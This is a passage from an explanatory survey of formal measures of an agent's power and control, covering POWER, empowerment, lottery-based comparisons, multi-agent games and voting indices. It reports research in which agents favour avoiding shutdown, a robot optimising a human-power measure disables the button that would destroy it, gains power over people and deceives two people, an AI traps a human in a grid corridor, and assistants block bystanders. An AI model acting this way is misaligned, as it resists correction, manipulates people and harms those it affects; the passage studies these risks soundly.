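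Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rearrangements favour entering it. If we accept this result, we could make agents harmless just by telling them about Dreamland. We could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then we can no longer use the number of states to predict what agents will do. This is a strong objection to using the theorem to predict behaviour. As a criticism of POWER as a measure of ability, it repeats the difficulty we met when we split *c* into a letter and a telephone call.

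### POWER when other agents act too

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), worked with Turner to extend the measure to several agents. Imagine that you have to produce a report with a team. How well you can do, for whatever kind of report you might want, depends on whether the others follow your instructions, sabotage you or pursue aims of their own. So we fix a strategy *t* for the others and define

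POWER_A(*t*) = E_g [ max over *s* of E(reward for goal *g* if A plays *s* and the others play *t*) ].

For each goal *g* that A might have, A picks its best strategy *s*, and we average the results over the goals. When A chooses, it knows its goal and how the others generally behave, but not how any random choices they make will turn out. In the hallway with the two switches, suppose A's possible goals are light and darkness. If B always leaves its switch up, A can get either, so its POWER is 1. If B tosses a coin, A's POWER is 1/2.

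Turner wrote in a comment on the post that he first considered having everyone else work against A, whatever goal A chose. That variant averages what A can *secure*. He decided it "wasn't quite right" because POWER is supposed to describe an agent's situation. For a single agent, the situation is the state it is in. In a game played once, it is what the other players are going to do, which the hostile variant discards. The variant also assumes that the others know A's goal and care only about thwarting it, which is rarely true of teammates.

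The drawback is that we have to know the other agents' strategies. A commenter on the post objected that working these out is a complex new problem, which the worst-case variant avoids. Stavrianos partly addresses this by focusing on Nash equilibria, and uses the definition to prove a theorem about games where the players have opposing interests. Turner adds that the definition does not cover the advantage of committing first.

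Suppose that each goal in the handover game gives a reward of 1 for one of the three outcomes and 0 for the others, and that the three goals are equally likely. If B's strategy is to pick *c*, A can get *a* by fixing it and *c* by handing over, but cannot get *b*, so A's POWER is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. If B would pick *b*, A can get *a* and *b*, and its POWER is again 2/3. The value is the same if B picks at random, because the chances of *b* and *c* always add up to 1.

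B's POWER depends on A. If A hands over to B, B can get *b* or *c*, so its POWER is 2/3. If A fixes *a*, B's POWER is 1/3, all of it from the goal *a*, which is achieved whatever B does. In Barry's terms, this 1/3 is luck. Chin and colleagues would exclude it as a foregone conclusion, but POWER includes it. For the same reason, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2.

If we swap B's payoffs from *b* and *c*, A's POWER stays at 2/3, as it should. But B's POWER doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, because A now expects *b* and so hands over. B has the same options as before and gains only because A likes what B wants. The calculation also assumes that B could adopt the goal *c* without A noticing and changing its plans, so B's POWER is partly an ability to surprise A.

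### Control in bits

*Empowerment* is a measure that requires no list of goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trace it to a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. It treats an agent's actions as messages and the resulting states as what arrives at the other end. The more an observer can learn about the action from the state, the more the agent determines the state. In symbols,

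empowerment = max over π of [*H*(outcome) − *H*(outcome | action)],

where *H* is uncertainty in bits and π specifies how often the agent chooses each action. The difference in brackets is the *mutual information* between action and outcome, and its maximum is the *capacity* of the channel.

In the handover game, A has two actions, and the outcome always reveals which one it took. If A takes each half the time, the difference is 1 bit, the most that two actions allow, so A's empowerment is 1 bit. This holds even if B picks at random, because either *b* or *c* shows that A handed over. When A hands over, B's empowerment is also 1 bit. When A fixes *a*, the outcome does not depend on B's plan, so B's empowerment is 0. Unlike POWER, B's empowerment is therefore no higher when A happens to fix the outcome B wants.

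| Measure on the handover game | A | B if A fixes *a* | B if A hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, three equally likely goals | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The same with everyone else hostile | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Turner dropped the hostile variant because, as its row shows, it gives B a score of 0 even when A is about to leave the whole choice to B. In intermediate cases, where A hands the choice to B with probability *q*, B's POWER is (1 + *q*)/3 and its empowerment is *q* bits, since B's choice affects the outcome only that often.

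Empowerment has its own weaknesses. It treats every difference between states alike, so if B can announce *c* by letter or by telephone, its empowerment rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Heitzig and Potham add that empowerment is hard to compute, so other researchers have used stand-ins such as the spread of final states under random behaviour. They also note that the behaviour that achieves the maximum "has no real use". It is typically quite random, because randomness carries the most information, whereas a person with a goal wants to act to serve that goal.

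### Comparing options without weighing goals

Tarsney avoids choosing a distribution over goals by comparing the options directly. He describes a situation by the *lotteries* available in it, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about by some strategy. One situation gives an agent at least as much power as another situation does if it offers every lottery the other offers, and strictly more if it also offers some that the other does not.

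This definition fits some familiar examples well. A destroyed agent can get only the lottery that results from doing nothing, and a surviving agent can usually get that lottery too by staying idle. Free information never reduces the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

Tarsney then asks what an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its goals. He imagines drawing the agent's utilities at random in a way that favours no outcome over another, rules out no pattern of utilities and leaves no chance of complete indifference. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Having more money may come close to this case when it makes every goal easier to reach.

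Few real choices are like this, since most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also counts one set as larger than another if it contains the other after the outcomes are relabelled, as in Turner and colleagues' theorems. This ranks more situations but is less useful for predicting what agents choose. Suppose one action gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and a second lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 in the first action, the second offers the same probabilities plus another option, so it counts as larger. Yet an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first action, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second. The two preferences are equally common.

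No refinement of this kind can rank every pair of situations and still predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. Tarsney proves this with an example, shown here for three outcomes. In situation X, the agent chooses one outcome to eliminate, and the other two each have probability 1/2. In situation Y, the agent chooses one outcome to have probability 3/5, and the other two each have probability 1/5.

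| Kind of agent | Expected utility in X | Expected utility in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the other two are worth 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the other two are worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Which situation gives an agent more power depends on whether the agent is easy to please and wants the power to prevent the one bad outcome, or hard to please and wants the power to promote the one good outcome. Tarsney considers averaging the highest probability that the agent can give to each possible set of outcomes. This average is 5.5/8 for X and 5.2/8 for Y, so X ranks higher, although every hard-to-please agent would choose Y.

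The same test can compare two agents that face the same outcomes. In the original handover game, where A fixes *a* and B would pick *c*, A can bring about any mixture of *a* and *c*, while B can bring about only *a*. A's set of reachable outcomes contains B's, so A has more power however we weigh the goals. If B prefers *b* and A hands over, A can get mixtures of *a* and *b*, and B can get mixtures of *b* and *c*. Neither set contains the other, so we can't use inclusion to rank the two agents.

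### Allowing for mistakes, beliefs and norms

All these measures assume that agents always find the best way to their goals. People don't, and someone with a thousand options and no idea what they do may have very little control. Heitzig and Potham build this into a measure of human power, which they designed as something for an AI system ("the robot") to increase. The robot makes no guess about what anyone actually wants. For each person, it computes the measure as follows:

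1. List the person's possible goals. Each is a set of states, chosen so that the person can reach it only once. How well the person can do on a goal is then just the probability of reaching it.
2. Estimate what the person expects from each action. The person has fixed beliefs about other people, which may reflect social norms such as driving on the right, and assumes that the robot will do the worst thing it has not bound itself to avoid.
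3. Predict what the person does. With probability ν they follow habit, which may also reflect a norm. Otherwise they choose each action with a probability proportional to *e*^(β*Q*), where *Q* is their own estimate from step 2. If β is 0 they choose at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably they pick what looks best.
4. Calculate *V*(*g*), the person's real chance of reaching goal *g* when they behave in this way, the robot follows its actual plan, and other people pursue goals of their own.
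5. Combine the chances into one number, *W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ, where the sum runs over all goals.

Someone who is sure of reaching whichever of *k* goals they choose has a *W* of log₂ *k* bits. The exponent ζ sets how strongly *W* favors reliability. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One person can choose either of two outcomes and be certain of getting it. Another can choose between two coin tosses, one that decides between the first two outcomes and one that decides between the other two. Both people have a POWER of 1/2 and an empowerment of 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the first has a *W* of log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the second has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

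Here is *W* for agent A in the handover game, with ζ = 2 and the three outcomes as goals.

| Case | Real chances of reaching *a*, *b*, *c* | *W* for A |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses perfectly and knows that B will pick *c* | 1, 0, 1 | 1 bit |
| A chooses perfectly and knows that B will toss a coin | 1, ½, ½ | 0.58 bits |
| B picks *c*; A knows this but takes the wrong action one time in ten | 0.9, 0, 0.9 | 0.70 bits |
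| B picks *c*, but A is sure that B will pick *b* | 1, 0, ½ | 0.32 bits |

In the last case, if A wants *c*, it believes neither action will lead there, so it picks at random. A's POWER is 2/3 and its empowerment is 1 bit in all four cases, so the additional terms capture differences that the simpler measures miss and that matter to anyone pursuing a goal.

Heitzig and Potham say they made the pessimistic assumption in step 2 to give the robot a reason to make binding promises, not because people really think this way. If B is the robot and intends to pick *c* but has not committed to anything, A expects the worst from handing over and again has only 0.32 bits. A binding promise by B to pick *c* raises this to 1 bit. *W* therefore partly describes human power and is partly designed to shape a robot's behaviour, which makes it less suitable as a neutral measure.

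To combine several people's power, the robot adds up 2^(−*W*) over everyone, where *W* is a person's power in bits, and tries to keep the sum small, now and in the future. Someone with a single choice between two options has 1 bit and contributes 1/2 to the sum. Taking that choice away raises the contribution to 1. The robot cannot make up for this by giving more options to another person who already has at least 1 bit, because that person's contribution starts at 1/2 or less and never reaches 0.

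Heitzig and Potham tested the idea mostly by calculation on small cases. A robot that increases *W* would offer about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With *e*^β = 10 and ζ = 2, it would stop at nine because more would confuse the person. If people give the wrong order one time in ten, a robot that considers only their present power would ask for confirmation twice before obeying. It would usually split money equally between two people.

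Some results are less reassuring. The robot would often leave its pause button working but disable the button that destroys it, because people can do more with its help. It could also gain more power than the people it serves, as a by-product of research that only it can use.

A robot that tries to increase people's power under this measure might even deceive them. In one example, two people each choose between cooperating and defecting. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, the defector succeeds for certain and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. The robot does best by making each believe that the other will defect, because each then cooperates. This raises their power according to the measure, although the robot has manipulated them.

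The only learning experiment used a small grid with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. The robot did not know which cell the human wanted to reach and learned only to increase the measure, with every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. So the formula can produce helpful behaviour without the robot guessing the human's goal, at least when the task is mostly to open one door. Heitzig and Potham did not check whether *W* matches people's sense of how much control they have, and they call for tests with human subjects in larger environments.

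### Which goals to count

The main objection to putting a number on mastery is that the number depends on the choice of goals and weights, as the handover game shows. If B prefers *b* to *c*, A hands over and can get *a* or *b*, while B can get *b* or *c*.

| Weights of *a*, *b*, *c* | POWER of A | POWER of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

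The agents and the rules are the same in every row, but which agent has more POWER changes. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the result depends on how we divide the outcomes. If we split *c* into a letter and a telephone call and give all four outcomes equal weight, A's POWER falls to 1/2 and B's rises to 3/4. Turner and colleagues say that POWER is sensitive to the distribution, and show that a distribution concentrated on the shutdown state gives that state the highest POWER.

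We could respond by accepting only comparisons that hold under every weighting. These are the comparisons by inclusion. If A's lotteries include all of B's, A can do at least as well for any goal. If they do not, Tarsney's proof implies that B can do better for some goal. In the original game, where A fixes *a*, no weighting can put B ahead. This is a good reason to trust that ranking, but the same requirement gives no ranking in the table above.

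Counting rearrangements, as Turner and colleagues do, doesn't decide between A and B in the table either. The weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 have three distinct arrangements. A is ahead in one, B is ahead in another, and they tie when *b* has the largest weight. Empowerment needs no weights, but only because whoever lists the outcomes has already decided which differences matter, as in the example of the letter and the telephone call.

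A better reply is that the weights should depend on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a tenant has control over a flat can give heating and locks a lot of weight and the color of the fuse box almost none. If we instead want to predict what an agent will choose, Tarsney argues that we need to know something about the process that gave it its goals. For trained AI systems, the reward function is only part of that process. Turner's own copy of Stavrianos's post now opens with a warning that treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception about how training works. Reward functions can still describe the tasks we use to measure an ability, even if no system has any of them as its goal.

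One can also vary the weights and see whether the conclusion changes. Heitzig and Potham do this for a robot that uses *W* to decide how to divide money between two people, each of whom can pay others to settle particular features of the world. They try giving less weight, and then far more weight, to very specific goals, which require many features to be just right. This changes the size of *W*, but the robot still splits the money equally.

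Another limitation remains under any choice of weights. Tarsney illustrates it with a group ordering pizza. Everyone wants mushrooms and green peppers, but they are all so deferential that they would go along with any other suggestion. Each person can therefore get any pizza, so each has a POWER of 1 under every weighting. The calculation changes one person's wishes at a time while everyone else stays just as deferential, so it doesn't show who would get their way if two people wanted different toppings and neither gave in.

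## Who prevails when goals conflict

Members of the deferential pizza group give in to each other, so they never find out who would win a disagreement. Suppose two of them stop giving in, and one insists on olives while the other insists on none. At most one of them can get their way, so we have to consider both wishes at once.

Bench-Capon and Dunne's *No Agent Is an Island* describes such clashes with an *option framework*, which lists the options each agent can choose and the pairs of options that cannot both happen. Each agent selects some of its own options that don't conflict with each other. If two agents select conflicting options, only one of the two happens, and the agent who selected it *controls the conflict*. Whoever sets up the framework decides in advance which agent controls each conflict. This decision can be arbitrary, follow a ranking of the agents, or follow a rule such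 as choosing the option with the greater total benefit.

An agent that controls conflicts does not necessarily do well. In one of Bench-Capon and Dunne's examples, A picks one of the options *p*, *q* and *r*, and B picks one of *s*, *t* and *u*. B controls the conflict between *q* and *s*, and A controls the one between *r* and *t*. Here is what A and B get, in that order, from each combination.

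| | B picks *s* | B picks *t* | B picks *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks *p* | 0, 3 | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |
| A picks *q* | −2, 3 (only *s* happens) | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A picks *r* | 1, 1 | 3, −2 (only *r* happens) | 3, 0 |

If both agents care only about their own payoffs, A never picks *q*, because *p* gives it more whatever B does. B's best choice is then *s*, whether A picks *p* or *r*, and A's best reply to *s* is *r*. Each gets 1, although *q* and *t* would have given each of them 4. Neither conflict arises. Even if the other agent were to win each conflict, *r* and *s* would still be an equilibrium.

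When there are more than two agents, the rule for settling conflicts lets even a request that fails block another. Suppose Ann wants to book a hall for the morning, Bob for the whole day and Cem for the afternoon. Bob outranks Ann, and Cem outranks Bob. Under Bench-Capon and Dunne's definition, Bob's request blocks Ann's even though Cem's blocks Bob's, so the hall is empty all morning. Bench-Capon and Dunne suggest that agents might revise their selections once they see which ones failed, which would let Ann book the hall for the morning.

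The framework also requires one of the two agents to win every conflict, but in some conflicts neither does. For example, if two lorries meet in the middle of a single-lane bridge and neither driver will reverse, neither gets across.

### Conflicts between goals

Bench-Capon and Dunne's conflicts are between actions, but agents can want incompatible things even when their actions are compatible. For example, A may want the hallway lamp on while B wants it off, even though any position of A's switch is compatible with any position of B's. We say that two goals *conflict* if no outcome satisfies both. An agent *prevails* in a conflict, or is dominant in it, if its goal comes about.

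In the handover game, we now ignore the original payoffs and give the agents opposed goals, so that B wants exactly the outcomes A does not want. There are six ways to do this.

| A's goal | B's goal | Who prevails | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | {*b*, *c*} | A | A fixes *a* |
| {*b*} | {*a*, *c*} | B | B picks *c* if A hands over |
| {*c*} | {*a*, *b*} | B | B picks *b* if A hands over |
| {*a*, *b*} | {*c*} | A | A fixes *a* |
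| {*a*, *c*} | {*b*} | A | A fixes *a* |
| {*b*, *c*} | {*a*} | A | A hands over |

A prevails in four conflicts and B in two. These are the same numbers we got by counting the goals each agent can force, so this count also depends on how we divide the outcomes.

Goals can also conflict without being exact opposites, and then it's possible that nobody prevails. If A wants only *b* and B wants only *c*, A cannot get *b*, because B would pick *c*. But A can fix *a*, so that neither gets what it wanted. An agent may therefore be able to stop another from prevailing without being able to prevail itself.

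### When neither side can force its goal

In *matching pennies*, two players, A and B, each put down a penny at the same moment, showing heads or tails. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. Neither can force a win, because each player's choices all lose to one of the other's. A table like the one for the handover game would have no entry for who prevails.

We can fill the gap with the guaranteed probabilities from the discussion of forcing. If A tosses its penny, it wins half the time whatever B does, and no other strategy guarantees more. The same is true of B. Suppose instead that each player writes down a number from one to three, and A wins only if the numbers match. A can then guarantee itself at most a one-in-three chance of winning, and B a two-in-three chance, each by choosing at random.

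These guarantees add up to 1 in both games. According to the *minimax theorem* from game theory, this is true of every finite game between two players with exactly opposed goals, provided they can choose at random and remember what they have seen and done. A single number, A's guarantee, therefore describes the conflict. It is 1 if A can force its goal, 0 if B can, and in between if neither can. By this measure, B has the advantage in the number game, though A will sometimes win.

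### Why POWER adds up in a constant-sum game

Stavrianos and Turner proved a theorem that connects conflict to POWER, the average best reward an agent can get over a range of goals. They use the version that holds the other players' strategies fixed. The theorem is about *constant-sum games*, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total *c*, so whatever one player gains, the others lose. If *s* lists everyone's strategies, then

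Σ POWER_*i*(*s*) ≥ *c*,

where the sum runs over all players *i*. The two sides are equal exactly when *s* is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof compares what each player could get with what it actually gets.

1. Let *u*_*i* be the payoff that player *i* can expect from the strategies in *s*, averaged over its possible goals.
2. POWER_*i* is the most that player *i* could expect if it changed its own strategy while the others kept theirs. One thing it could do is carry on as it is, so POWER_*i* is at least *u*_*i*.
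3. Add these inequalities for all the players. The left side is their total POWER. The right side is their total expected payoff, which is *c*, because the payoffs add up to *c* whatever happens.
4. The totals are equal only if POWER_*i* equals *u*_*i* for every player. This means that no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Total POWER therefore exceeds *c* by the sum of the gains the players are missing. Here is total POWER in matching pennies, with a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, so *c* is 1.

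| Strategies | POWER of A | POWER of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both toss their pennies | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B always plays heads, A tosses | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Both play heads three times in four | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| Both always play heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, A wins every time. B still has a POWER of 1 because it could win every time by switching to tails. In the second row, B's predictable play raises A's POWER but leaves B's unchanged. In general, a player who improves its strategy gains no POWER by this definition, but may reduce its opponents' POWER because they can no longer exploit its mistakes. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because a perfect player in either seat would beat the beginner in the other.

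The theorem restricts which goals we can average over. Stavrianos's statement requires the payoffs to add up to *c* for every combination of goals. If A's reward for an outcome changed with A's goal while B's goal stayed the same, the total would change too, so the condition, taken literally, allows each player only one goal. The proof also works if we draw the players' goals together, so that B wants the pennies to differ whenever A wants them to match, and vice versa. But if each player's goal can vary independently, as it should in a measure of mastery, the total payoff is no longer constant.

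One reader of Stavrianos's post objected that the theorem only formalised something obvious, since the better one side plays in a game of pure opposition, the less the others can achieve. Turner replied that it had not been obvious to him, because he had expected total POWER to be constant however well the players played, and that he did not believe the theorem at first. He also valued a proof that used the same concept of power as the single-agent results. The reader then realised they had taken POWER to mean something like the chance of winning, rather than how well a player could do if nobody else changed strategy, and liked the theorem a little more.

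Another reader found it odd that total POWER can be highest when everyone plays badly, and suggested measuring a player's share of the total instead. That share would not show who prevails either, because when both players always play heads, each has half the total POWER but A wins every time.

At equilibrium, POWER does show who prevails, because Step 4 implies that each player's POWER then equals the payoff it expects. In a constant-sum game between two players with one goal each, this payoff is also the most that each can guarantee. How well an agent could do, how well it does and how well it can be sure of doing are therefore equal. In other cases the three can differ, so researchers have to choose which one they mean by control.

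Stavrianos concludes more generally that when one player gains POWER, others tend to lose it, which he calls *power-scarcity*. The theorem supports this for equilibria of constant-sum games, but not for players who make mistakes, since both players gain POWER if they switch from tossing their pennies to always playing heads.

### Goals that conflict only in part

Most conflicts leave the parties something to agree on. Only step 3 of the proof assumes that total payoff is constant, so the other steps also apply to games where it varies. At any equilibrium of these games, each player's POWER for its possible goals equals its expected payoff. Total POWER therefore equals total payoff and is limited only to the extent that total payoff is.

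For example, suppose each agent's only possible goal in the handover game is given by its original payoffs. At the equilibrium, A fixes *a*, so A has a POWER of 1 and B has 0. If we change the rules so that B can only pick *b*, A hands over, and POWER rises to 2 for A and 1 for B because both prefer *b* to *a*.

Stavrianos and Turner went on to look for a number that measures how far players' interests agree, hoping to relate it to the scarcity of POWER. Their main candidate is

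α = (largest total payoff from any one outcome) − (sum of each player's largest payoff).

α is 0 if some outcome is every agent's favorite. Otherwise it is negative, and its size is the amount by which the largest total payoff falls short of the sum of the agents' largest individual payoffs. In the handover game, outcome *b* gives the largest total, 3, while each agent's largest payoff is 2, so α = 3 − 4 = −1.

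Matching pennies also has an α of 1 − 2 = −1, although its players have nothing to agree on. α also depends on the units of payoff. Multiplying B's payoffs in the handover game by ten leaves B's preferences unchanged but lowers α to −2. Stavrianos and Turner acknowledge that adding one very good but implausible outcome, such as winning the lottery, can also change α drastically.

Stavrianos and Turner also considered the covariance of the players' payoffs, which is positive if the payoffs tend to rise and fall together. But covariance is 0 whenever nobody's behavior involves chance, so in that case it cannot distinguish friends from enemies. They did not claim to have found the right measure, and left open how any of these measures relates to the scarcity of POWER.

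*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) instead adapts a social-science model of disputes among people and applies it in two case studies, one of them on autonomous vehicles. Its score depends on which agents we observe, the problem area and how far the agents' weighted preferences conflict. Such a score can measure how much conflict there is in a group, but not who would prevail.

### A human and an AI on a grid

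Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, asked whether two agents come into conflict even when their goals are unrelated. They put two simulated agents, a "human" and an "AI", on a small grid where each can move one cell at a time, and calculated the POWER of both as follows:

1. Draw one reward function for the human and one for the AI. Each gives a random number between 0 and 1 to every pair of positions that the two agents can occupy.
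2. Find the human's best strategy when the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze the human's strategy and find the AI's best strategy against it.
4. Repeat this for many draws, and average what each agent gets from each pair of starting positions.

Harris and simonsdsuo keep the human's strategy fixed because they assume that the AI learns far faster than the human. The human's number therefore measures how well the human does with habits it learned before the AI became competent, rather than how well it could do if it adapted. The AI's number is closer to POWER as we defined it earlier, since the AI plays its best against the human's actual strategy.

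Harris first tried the method on a three-by-three grid, which has 81 pairs of positions. He calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across these pairs. A correlation of 1 means their POWER rises and falls together, and a negative correlation means positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

If the two agents always have the same reward function, the correlation is 1. The human even has slightly more POWER with the human in a corner and the AI in the center (0.921) than with their positions reversed (0.914). Harris attributes this to the AI looking after their shared interests more capably than the human can.

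If the agents' reward functions are unrelated, the correlation falls to about −0.5. Harris calls this *instrumental misalignment by default*, meaning that the agents compete over useful positions even though their ultimate goals are unrelated. He then gave the agents the same reward function in some draws and unrelated ones in the rest. The correlation stayed negative until they shared a reward function in about 20% of draws, though the exact threshold depends on how one mixes the two cases.

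Harris and simonsdsuo then moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells. They kept the reward functions unrelated, and varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether both could be in the same cell.

| How much the agents value the future | Both can occupy one cell | They cannot occupy one cell |
|---|---|---|
| Little (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| A lot (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents conflict less when they are forbidden to share a cell. Each can then block the other's next step, so both have less POWER when they are adjacent and do better by keeping their distance. For example, when the AI is next to the human in a corridor, the human's POWER is 0.680 if they can share a cell and 0.640 if they cannot.

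For far-sighted agents, the same rule makes the conflict worse, because the AI can use it to trap the human. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in that corridor and the AI is close enough to block the exit, and the human's POWER is much lower there. Harris and simonsdsuo were surprised by how suddenly this appeared as they raised γ. When γ was below about 0.9, the AI gained no visible benefit from being able to block the corridor.

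These results are weaker evidence of conflict between unrelated goals than they seem. The reward functions assign numbers to pairs of positions, so the human's reward depends on where the AI is, even if the agents can pass through each other. If each agent instead cared only about its own cell and both could occupy the same one, the AI's position would make no difference to the human's POWER, nor the human's to the AI's, and the correlation across all pairs of positions would be 0. The agents' goals are unrelated in the sense that knowing one doesn't help predict the other, but each agent's reward still depends on what the other does. When the agents can share a cell, this dependence is the source of the conflict.

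The correlation also doesn't measure which agent is ahead. It stays the same if we halve one agent's POWER everywhere, so a value of −0.5 could describe two evenly matched rivals or a strong agent facing a weak one. Harris and simonsdsuo's calculation gives the AI an advantage from the start, because only the AI can respond to the other agent's strategy.

A reader asked Harris how the definition would apply to chess or go, where a well-placed piece seems to give a player power. The reader suggested that this power is the ability to answer whatever the opponent does in a way that serves one goal, winning. Harris acknowledged that the definition is not very useful in such a case. It could only describe a human playing against a superintelligent AI, not two roughly equal opponents. He thinks the model is useful for the limiting case in which an AI learns much faster than people, but not for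 the period before that. He and simonsdsuo say their results show that these effects can exist, not how common they are.

### Helping one person at another's expense

A conflict can also involve a third agent trying to help one side. Some researchers have proposed training AI assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which is how much information the person's actions can carry into the future state. The assistant then doesn't have to guess what the person wants. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) examines how such an assistant affects other people.

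The simulations take place on small grids with walls, movable boxes and three agents. The assistant helps one simulated person, the *user*, and ignores another, the *bystander*. In the four example grids, the user and the bystander each get a reward for reaching the same cell, in some cases after picking up a key. They can stand on that cell at the same time, so their goals don't conflict.

Yang and colleagues tried four objectives for the assistant. The first was an estimate of the user's empowerment that assumes the user moves at random, because the assistant doesn't know how the user will behave. The others were the variance of the states the user might end up in, the number of states the user could reach, and how evenly random movement would spread the user over those states. In one grid, all four objectives led the assistant to block the hallway with a box, which left the bystander with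 less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random.

In another version of the paper, Yang and colleagues tested whether this happens in 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They compared an assistant that increases the user's empowerment with one that infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

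| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around and push or pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The percentages have standard errors of up to five points, and the difference between the two objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it may have less need to get in the bystander's way. The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that knows where the user is going treats the bystander's movements as interference and stops them. An assistant that increases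 empowerment already accounts for the bystander moving at random, so it has less reason to freeze it.

The assistant hindered the bystander in several ways. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved them toward the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal cell for the rest of the run. In another, the assistant lined up boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it.

In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box where it was. This counts as disempowerment because Yang and colleagues compare the assistant with one that acts at random, which sometimes moves the box by accident. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander has lost nothing. So the percentages combine cases where the assistant took something away with cases where it failed to help. We would need a different baseline to separate them.

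Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 generated layouts, in 106 of which an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. The assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander in just 27% to 56% of the 400 random layouts, so the frequency of disempowerment evidently depends a great deal on the choice of layouts.

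A simple sum also allows the assistant to reduce one person's empowerment if doing so increases another's by more. Heitzig and Potham's way of combining people's power rules out some of these trades. Yang and colleagues weight the two people equally, but acknowledge that it is unsettled whose empowerment should count for more. With several bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each one can do.

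The experiments use only small grids and measure empowerment only three steps ahead. The bystander never adapts to the assistant, whereas a real person who kept finding the hallway blocked might take another route or complain. Still, the example grids show that one person can lose control as another gains it, even though both could have reached their goals. This happens because they share a hallway and the assistant's objective leaves one of them out.

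## How much one agent can help or harm another

In Yang and colleagues' simulations, an assistant made things worse for a bystander without aiming to. The simulations don't show how much the assistant could have helped or harmed the bystander if it had tried. To find that out, we can change what one agent wants, leave the other agents as they are, and work out how the outcome changes. By this measure, an agent has no power if changing what it wants makes no difference to the outcome, even if it always gets what it wants.

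### Who can swing a vote

Voting is the simplest case, because each voter wants a proposal either to pass or to fail. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess own a firm and have 3, 2 and 1 votes. A proposal needs 4 of the 6 votes to pass. A voter is *pivotal* when the result would change if only that voter switched sides.

The *Penrose–Banzhaf index*, which Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965, is the fraction of the ways the others could vote in which a voter is pivotal. Sam and Tess can vote in four ways, and Ruth is pivotal unless both vote no. Sam and Tess are each pivotal only if Ruth votes yes and the other votes no.

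In the *Shapley–Shubik index*, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, the voters join the yes side one at a time. A voter's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter brings the total up to the quota. There are six orders here. If Ruth comes first, whoever comes second completes the four votes. In the other four orders, Ruth completes them.

| Owner | Share of the votes | Penrose–Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
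|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Sam | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tess | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Sam has twice as many votes as Tess but no more power, because either of them can only help pass a proposal by adding to Ruth's three votes. Luxembourg, whose vote could never change the outcome on the Commission's proposals under the Treaty of Rome, scores 0 on both indices.

The indices differ because they treat different patterns of opinion as likely. The Penrose–Banzhaf index is the chance that a voter is pivotal if everyone decides by tossing a coin. The Shapley–Shubik index is the chance that a voter is pivotal if every number of yes votes, from none to all, is equally likely. Real voters may fit neither assumption. For example, if Sam and Tess always vote alike, and vote yes half the time, Ruth is pivotal only half the time.

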